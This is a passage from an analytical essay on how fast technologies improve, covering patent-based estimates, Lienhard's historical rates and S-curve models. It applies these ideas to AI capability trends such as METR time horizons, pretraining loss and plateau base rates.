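The youngest technology improved fastest only in data transfer, and it improved slowest in lamps, batteries and monitors. Among the 41 pairs of technologies that share a market but were introduced in different years, the younger one improved faster in 18 and more slowly in 21, with two ties. By the rates that Sood and colleagues calculated from steps and waits, the younger one improved faster in 21 pairs and more slowly in 15, with five ties, which is still not far from an even split.

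So the overall correlation comes largely from differences between markets. Data transfer is a young market in this sample and improves quickly, while lighting is old and mostly improves slowly. The results of the step-and-wait model are consistent with this. After allowing for the year of introduction, later entrants to a market took smaller steps, and their waits were not significantly different.

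Sood and colleagues expected newer technologies to improve faster, partly because research now has more money, more people and better tools. But those are period effects, which should help the makers of old technologies too. The researchers also expected old technologies to mature, which is an age effect. A technology's year of introduction can't be used to separate these explanations. The number of improvement steps it has already gone through is a better proxy for its age, and improvement did not slow as that number rose.

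### Domains with newer patents

Benson and Magee used patent dates instead. For each of 28 domains, they compared the average publication year of its US patents from 1976 to mid-2013 with the domain's k. Domains with newer patents tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.54 (p = 0.003). After they controlled for how often a domain's patents were cited and the age of the patents it cited, an average date one year later was associated with a k about 0.024 higher.

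This test can't show whether improvement slows as a technology ages, because each domain has a single k for the whole period. A domain whose improvement slowed could have the same k as one that improved at a steady rate.

The average patent date is also a poor guide to when a technology began. If inventors in a domain take out the same number of patents every year, the average for this period is late 1994, whether the domain is 40 years old or 400. The earliest average in the data is almost exactly the same. The average moves to 2000 if patenting grows by 5% a year, and to 2004 if it grows by 10%. A very old technology can therefore look new when inventors become interested in it again. The correlation may mean only that inventors move into technologies that are improving quickly.

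Benson and Magee wrote in their discussion that many of their faster domains had improved rapidly for more than 35 years and that none had "appreciably yet slowed". This was already out of date for magnetic storage when they published in 2015, because disk density growth had slowed sharply after 2011.

### Lienhard's break in the 1830s

Lienhard thought that a technology's rate of improvement depended strongly on when it appeared and not at all on its age. In his 14 histories, each technology improved at a constant rate, but those that appeared after the 1830s improved faster than earlier ones.

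| When the technology's record begins | Technologies | Range of k |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 4 | 2.1% to 3.2% |
| 1841–1884 | 5 | 3.1% to 10.2% |
| 1896–1959 | 5 | 22% to 92% |

He summarised the pattern with a simple rule. Technologies introduced before 1832 took about 40 years to improve by a factor of e, or 2.7. For those introduced after 1832, that time shrank exponentially with the date of introduction, so a technology introduced 25 years after another had twice its k. The rule fits the later technologies well, with a correlation of 0.92.

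Lienhard explained this by arguing that technological advances had begun to drive further advances. He drew on the historian Donald Cardwell, who saw a turning point in the mid-nineteenth century, when science and technology converged and professional engineers and research laboratories multiplied. Lienhard held that laboratories did not speed up old technologies, though one would expect them to. His reason was that society tolerates a faster pace only in new technologies. His main evidence was the series for land transport speed, which combines trains and racing cars.

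The apparent cohort effect could be partly an age effect. Lienhard followed the four oldest technologies for between 108 and 520 years, but the five youngest for only 17 to 64. If rates start high and then fall, a short record of a young technology will cover only the fast period.

This happened with chips, the youngest technology in his data. He gave the number of components per circuit a k of 0.71 for 1959 to 1976, which means it doubled about once a year. Triulzi and Magee give transistors per processor a k of 0.363 for 1972 to 2006. The metrics differ slightly, but Gordon Moore's forecast also suggests a slowdown, since in 1975 he changed it from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Chips therefore improved at about half their early rate for the next three decades. This is one of the clearer cases of a rate falling early in a technology's life, long before chips were close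 to a physical limit.

Lienhard's rule also failed as a forecast. In 1979 he calculated that, if the trend continued, a newly invented device would improve by a factor of e every eight months and by a factor of 5 million every decade. For a technology from 1977, the rule gives a k of about 1.4, but Sood and colleagues measured 0.44 for optical fibre, which they date to that year. The highest rate Magee's group measured in any domain was 0.651, for optical telecommunications.

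The rise in improvement rates between clocks and computers is still too large to dismiss. Some new technologies of the twentieth century improved far faster than any from the eighteenth, but the later data don't support the claim that the rate keeps doubling with each generation.

### How slow newcomers disappear

Benson and Magee suggest a "Darwinian" reason why newer surviving technologies might improve faster. Inventors start many technologies, but companies continue to develop only those that improve faster than the technology already in use.

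Suppose the established technology has a k of 0.05 and a newcomer starts with a tenth of its performance. If the newcomer also has a k of 0.05, it never catches up. To catch up within 20 years, it needs a k of about 0.165. Once it has replaced the established technology, the next newcomer that starts a tenth as good needs a k of about 0.28 to catch up in the same time. Rates among the surviving technologies therefore rise with each replacement, even if inventors in 1980 produced the same mix of fast and slow technologies as inventors in 1880.

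This selection effect would make younger technologies improve faster even if technologies didn't slow with age and invention weren't accelerating overall. But it doesn't apply to every replacement. Chang and Baek found that many new technologies were already better than the old ones at their first serious use, and such a technology can replace the old one even with a low improvement rate (k). Others survive because they offer something different, as flat screens did. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would need performance records for technologies that failed, and almost nobody keeps those.

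### Estimating rates from patent citations

Most technologies have no long performance record, so Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for patent measures that could predict the improvement rate, k. The best predictor they found was the centrality of the earlier patents that a domain's patents cite.

A patent is central if it lies on many chains of citations. For example, if a patent builds, directly or indirectly, on 10 earlier patents, and 20 later ones build on it, it connects 200 pairs. The method compares each patent's centrality score with the scores in 1,000 randomly rearranged citation networks, then ranks it against patents from the same year, so that a patent doesn't score highly just because of its filing date. A domain's centrality is the average rank of its patents, from 0 to 1, where each patent's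 rank is based on the patents it cites.

To choose the predictor, Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the thirty domains and tested it on the other half. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in k. They then fitted the regression to all thirty. These are some of the results:

| Domain | Average centrality | Measured k | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
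| Milling machines | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Aircraft | 0.32 | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Incandescent lighting | 0.41 | 0.045 | 0.101 |
| LEDs | 0.58 | 0.362 | 0.281 |
| Processors | 0.65 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computing | 0.78 | 0.330 | 1.020 |

The method puts slow and fast domains in roughly the right order, but the estimate for a single domain can easily be off by a factor of two. The error for computing is larger because the estimated k nearly doubles with each 0.1 increase in centrality, so when centrality is high, small differences in it change the estimate a lot.

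Singh and colleagues applied this regression to 1,757 domains, which together cover nearly all US patents from 1976 to 2015. They estimated improvement rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and the 20 fastest domains all involve software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* (2021) gives a slightly narrower range for the final version of the study, from 2% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a kind of information exchange system. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year.

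The very high rates estimated for software call for more caution than the rest. None of the thirty measured domains is software, and the top estimate is 3.5 times the highest rate Magee's group had measured. For electronic computing, which has the highest centrality of the thirty, the method's estimate was three times the measured rate. Software may well improve faster than most hardware, but these estimates can't show that it improves at 200% a year.

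Niggli and Rutzer (2023), in *Digital technologies, technological improvement rates, and innovations “Made in Switzerland”*, also conclude that progress is currently fastest in digital technologies. They use the same 1,757 estimates, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

### Whether the estimates could reveal a slowdown

Singh and colleagues' estimates can't detect a domain slowing down, because the method gives each domain a constant k. Calculating centrality separately for each decade wouldn't fix this. The method ranks patents only against others from the same year, so a slowdown that affected every technology equally, such as every k halving in 2000, would leave the estimates unchanged. A domain that slowed while others didn't might fall in the ranking. But Triulzi and Magee say they chose centrality partly because its predictions depended little on which years of patents they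 used, and that stability makes it worse at detecting change. The method estimates a k of 0.234 for magnetic storage from patents that run to 2015, although the k for disk density had been about 0.08 since 2012.

To detect a slowdown, researchers need performance measurements from at least two periods in the same domain. Most of the software domains at the top of the list have no earlier measurements available for comparison.

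## What each pattern predicts for AI and what the measurements show

AI is one of the few kinds of software that researchers have measured repeatedly. The best-known series comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models on software tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this metric, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is an improvement rate (k) of 1.19, nearly twice the highest rate that Magee's group measured in any technological domain.

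### Four forecasts from one history

Someone who expects a constant rate extends the straight line on the logarithmic plot and allows for errors that widen every year. The slope is hard to choose because recent doublings came faster than the long-run average. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table projects that estimate two years ahead.

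| Doubling time | k | Time horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 130 hours, or about 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 770 hours, or about 19 working weeks |
| 3.5 months | 2.38 | 1,390 hours, or about 35 working weeks |

In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, a five-year forecast based on only the last two years of data has about twice the expected squared error of one based on the last seven. This calculation assumes that the underlying rate of improvement never changed. If the rate changed in 2024, the older data are misleading.

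An S-curve predicts that k will fall as AI approaches a ceiling, or as spending and computing power stop growing. Nobody knows where a ceiling for AI would be, but if there is one, the slowdown could be quick. A logistic curve takes 4.4/r years to go from 10% of its ceiling to 90%, and its improvement rate falls from 90% of r to 10% of r over that time. This is 44 years for a technology with an r of 0.10, less than four years with an r of 1.19, and about two with an r of 2.08. A steady trend up to last year is therefore weaker evidence about the next five years for AI than for batteries.

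In a chain of S-curves, one method can level off while AI as a whole keeps improving. Large language models have already improved through at least two methods. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Since 2024, developers have also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If pretraining levelled off, reinforcement learning could keep AI improving for a while, but continued improvement would depend on a third method arriving before reinforcement learning levelled off too.

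The step-and-wait pattern predicts pauses of unknown length. Developers release leading models every few months, so the best available performance rises in steps whether or not the pattern holds. A year without a new record would be a long wait by recent standards, but under this pattern it wouldn't imply that AI had reached a limit.

### Which technology is getting older

Large language models are less than ten years old. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became dominant in the 2010s, and attempts to build machine intelligence go back to the 1950s. If language models level off and another kind of neural network overtakes them, language models will have followed an S-curve, but deep learning might not have slowed.

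Magee defines a domain as one function and one body of knowledge, which doesn't settle whether reasoning models are a new domain. One could argue that they belong to one that began in 2024, because they use reinforcement learning, an old field with its own literature. METR's series includes models from before and after 2024, so it tracks language models in general. A researcher choosing what to work on needs a separate curve for each method, while a government planning for job losses needs the broadest one.

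Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result as similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a model could handle day-long programming jobs but fail at other kinds of jobs that take minutes.

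### Scores that have to level off

A test score is bounded, so it will follow an S-curve even if the ability behind it improves at a constant rate. For example, if all the questions on a test are equally hard and a model's odds of answering one correctly triple every year, its score will rise slowly from near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Test score |
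|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.8 | 93% |
| 6 | 38 | 97% |

The score rises by 27 points in the third year and by only 5 in the sixth, though the odds triple in both. A chart of old AI tests therefore always looks like a set of S-curves, and it can't show whether AI is slowing down.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many tests into one number. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, it relies on item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version,

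log odds of success = ability − difficulty

so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line on such an index therefore represents a constant percentage growth in odds. The zero point is arbitrary, however, so one can't calculate k from the index. One can only compare its slope in different periods.

Tasks can be any length, so time horizons have no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure them up to the length of the tasks it has. Its older task suite contains few very long tasks, and METR labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate of its time horizon is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

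METR's series on the older suite stops in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, because the testers had run out of hard enough tasks. In a list of record results, readers could mistake that stop for a plateau.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The paper proposes that all developers report this metric.

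*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, these slopes are also values of k for the inverse of perplexity. At the later pace, OpenAI reduces loss as much in about five and a half months as it did in the preceding three years or so.

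An ageing technology should instead improve by smaller and smaller amounts, and so should loss in particular. According to standard scaling laws, the part of the loss that a better model could remove falls by a fixed percentage each time computing power doubles, so the absolute reductions shrink. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as support for its title, and they do contradict the claim that pretraining could no longer improve by 2025.

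The data are less decisive about how fast pretraining will improve from now on. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up in about March 2026 by applying the accumulated research to a model code-named Spud. On that account, the slow period was unusually slow and the fast one can't last, so the average over both is more informative. If the last model in the fit dates from about September 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year overall, roughly double the earlier rate and just over a quarter of the later one.

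This explanation fits a step-and-wait pattern well, though gw offers it as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. We can't distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration with only a few models over a few months. The choice of text could also affect the results, because models trained on more code will probably predict code better, even if they improve less at everything else.

### Why other indexes did not jump

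A faster fall in loss should also raise scores on capability tests, unless much of the improvement in capability comes from something other than lower loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that share using models whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from better pretraining and half from what developers did afterwards.

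These proportions make OpenAI's figures puzzling. If pretraining supplied 48% of the progress and then became 7.1 times as fast, while everything else continued as before, the ECI should have risen nearly four times as fast. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output, meaning the text they write while working on a problem.

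Another possibility is that the proportions for open models don't apply to OpenAI's models. Ivanov is unsure whether they do. Developers of open models can improve them without improving their pretraining by training on the answers of stronger closed models, but the leading company has no stronger model to learn from.

Ivanov's result is still good evidence for the chain of S-curves. If pretraining stopped improving, progress on the index would continue at roughly half its pace, at least until the other methods reached their own limits.

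### Speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic measures its models on an internal version of the ECI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that this index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had access to internal evidence for the assessment and concluded that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

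Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is easier to accept than the explanation for it, because the acceleration also appears in public data.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and got the same benefit from it. On the public ECI, the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research.

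If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace is the steep part of a second S-curve and should slow once the company has exhausted the method. If METR is right, better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, and k could keep rising. The next year of data should help distinguish these explanations. If the slope doubles a third time without a new training method, it would be hard to attribute the increase to another company catching up.

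Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four metrics and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a public index based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration was limited to the kinds of task that developers trained for, and k for AI in general rose by less than the main indexes imply.

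| Measurement | Periods compared | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2022 to February 2026, and since | 7.1 times as fast |
| Anthropic's internal index | Year to October 2025, and year to October 2026 | About twice as fast |
| Index based on WeirdML V2 | Before and after reasoning models arrived | No change |
| Public ECI, best model from any company | Before and after mid-to-late 2024 | About twice as fast |

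Progress did not slow in any of the four measurements, but they differ on whether it accelerated and by how much. Because they use different yardsticks, it is unclear how much of that difference reflects AI itself. OpenAI's loss data alone would lead a reader to expect explosive progress, whereas the WeirdML V2 results closely fit a constant rate.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

In November 2026, METR replaced its task suite with one that has much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but results were weaker on work that calls for judgement. For example, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none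 of the tests useful.

Progress may be slower on such work because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether someone chose the right research question. Different kinds of work could therefore have different values of k, just as motors and microchips do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks exaggerate the level and growth of what AI can do. Naam compared extrapolated METR figures with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when comparing the same models, but it is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

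The time horizon on real work could be much shorter than the horizon on benchmarks and still grow at the same rate. If real work were always 40 times as hard as benchmark tasks of the same length, both horizons would double equally often. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. That would be evidence of a lower k on real work, though four months is a short period.

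Impossible tasks can also limit an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks in a company are impossible for any model, perhaps because it lacks the permissions or the instructions are wrong, a model has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam acknowledges this objection, and it is a good reason to look at lower success rates too.

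The internal data support Naam's claim that real work is much harder than benchmark tasks. But OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, so the data don't suggest that AI has stopped getting better at real work.

### How solid the time-horizon trend is

The older METR series covers seven years, longer than any of the company data, and its doubling time has shortened. The first three rows below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last row comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses METR's revised estimates from early 2026.

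| Period | Doubling time | k |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.4 |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 1.9 |
| Recent models, revised estimates | About 3.5 months | 2.4 |

If k has really doubled, that is evidence against both simple views, though weaker evidence against Magee's. Nagy and colleagues found the same kind of acceleration in information technology as a whole.

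The measurements depend heavily on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in those estimates, including estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every time horizon without changing the doubling time.

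An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average expert's. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reports, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, estimating how difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both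 are tenfold increases.

This easy stretch may explain some of the progress before 2025, possibly including the acceleration of 2024, but progress didn't slow once models had passed it. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. The time horizon therefore doubled every 5.2 months, with much of that growth inside the easy stretch. From o3 to Opus 4.6, when all of the growth was beyond the easy stretch, it doubled about every 3.6 months.

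This comparison is rough because it combines figures from different versions of METR's analysis. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time from 2 to 6 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons grew exponentially, but their results cast doubt on whether doubling the horizon from 4 minutes to 8 minutes is as much progress as doubling it from 4 hours to 8 hours.

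### A sigmoid for AI

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the most direct attempt to fit an S-curve to AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025, so the slowdown should already have begun when they wrote in February 2026.

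METR had considered a logistic curve and rejected it because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of such a curve is almost no help in estimating its ceiling. Magee made the same objection to fitting logistic curves to data on chips. Ge and colleagues reply that the choice of curve is open, and that METR hadn't published enough evidence to rule out their curve.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure errors. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimises squared errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. If a curve predicts 8 minutes for GPT-4, whose time horizon is 4 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. For GPT-5, at 137 minutes, an error of just 10% gives a squared error of 188. The method Ge and colleagues used therefore fits the last few models closely and gives little weight to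 the first five years, where exponential growth is easiest to see.

By this measure, where lower is better, the sigmoid scores 27 and METR's exponential scores 340. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model made of exponentials, which scored 2,875. That model includes METR's exponential as a special case, so it could hardly score worse in a fair comparison. The scores partly reflect how each curve was fitted, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair.

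Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Since o3 was released before the inflection date and GPT-5 after it, half the ceiling would lie between their time horizons of 110 and 137 minutes, and the full ceiling between about 3.7 and 4.6 hours. The table compares this ceiling with two exponential trends that start from GPT-5 in August 2025.

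| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Below 4.6 hours | Below 4.6 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 4.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Measured | About 5 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The simple sigmoid failed almost immediately, since even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above its ceiling. METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the paper, but the paper's data end with a slightly older model.

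The seven-month trend was also too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied, but by March already considered the forecast much too conservative. The post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had suggested that reinforcement learning might give a one-time boost, worth less than a year of progress, after which the old pace would return, but it had not returned by February 2026.

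### The sigmoid that could still be right

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which a time horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for pretrained ability and one for reasoning. They also prove that in models of this kind, performance grows exponentially while every component is young, the growth rate drops each time a component matures, and performance levels off after the last one has matured.

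For example, if three methods each contribute 0.4 to k, the rate starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.8, then 0.4, then zero. With a fixed set of methods, the rate therefore falls long before the plateau. In METR's data, however, k rose between 2019 and 2025. The version Ge and colleagues fitted can allow for a rise, because reasoning starts to multiply the time horizon only with the first reasoning model, in September 2024.

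The results from early 2026 can't refute this second model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and falls behind only after that. The divergence is hard to test because METR's older series ends in May and the newer results use different tasks. The continued exponential growth in some capabilities in METR's November update counts against an imminent plateau, but the two forecasts may still be close a few months after the predicted divergence.

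OpenAI's data provide a separate test of one component of the fitted model, pretrained ability. In the model, pretrained ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and should have been levelling off since. OpenAI's pretraining loss instead began to fall much faster in February 2026. Loss and time horizons measure different things, so the model could still hold with a different account of pretraining, but its explanation for the plateau it predicts is now less plausible.

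What remains of Ge and colleagues' argument is that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, and they write that their model can't predict whether that will happen. Anyone who believes progress comes from a chain of S-curves would agree. Before reasoning models arrived, people had expected deep learning to plateau. The record of sigmoid forecasts so far is a reason to distrust predicted dates for the plateau, including the next one.

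### A base rate for plateaus

Histories of other technologies give a rough answer to how likely a plateau is. AI Impacts counted 18 plateaus in eleven series, against about 460 years of progress. Dividing one by the other gives 0.039 plateaus per year of progress, or about 4% a year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a plateau starts within five years is

1 − (1 − 0.039)^5 = 0.18

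or 18%. Even if the 18 plateaus were independent of each other, chance alone would leave a range of about 11% to 27%. They weren't independent, because the Second World War probably caused several of them.

The figure is weak evidence about AI for other reasons too. The series are mostly records of physical things, such as bridges and superconductors, and several entered the sample because they contained a sudden jump. The shortest plateau in the count lasts five years, so the 18% doesn't cover pauses of a year or two, and even a pause that short would be a major event in AI.

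Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for timing plateaus. A typical period of progress in the data lasts 20 years. Lienhard found that land speed improved by 2.1% a year, which compounds to about 52% over that period. METR's time horizons double every four months, so they improve that much in about ten weeks. If plateaus arrived after a fixed amount of improvement, AI would have stalled about a dozen times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

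One of the eleven series improved about as fast as AI. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, a k of 1.44, which is between the long-run and recent rates for METR's time horizons. The record then did not rise for 19 years. Extrapolating the trend in 1976 would have overestimated the record by a factor of more than a million within a decade, even though the data were excellent and the trend was nearly a straight line.
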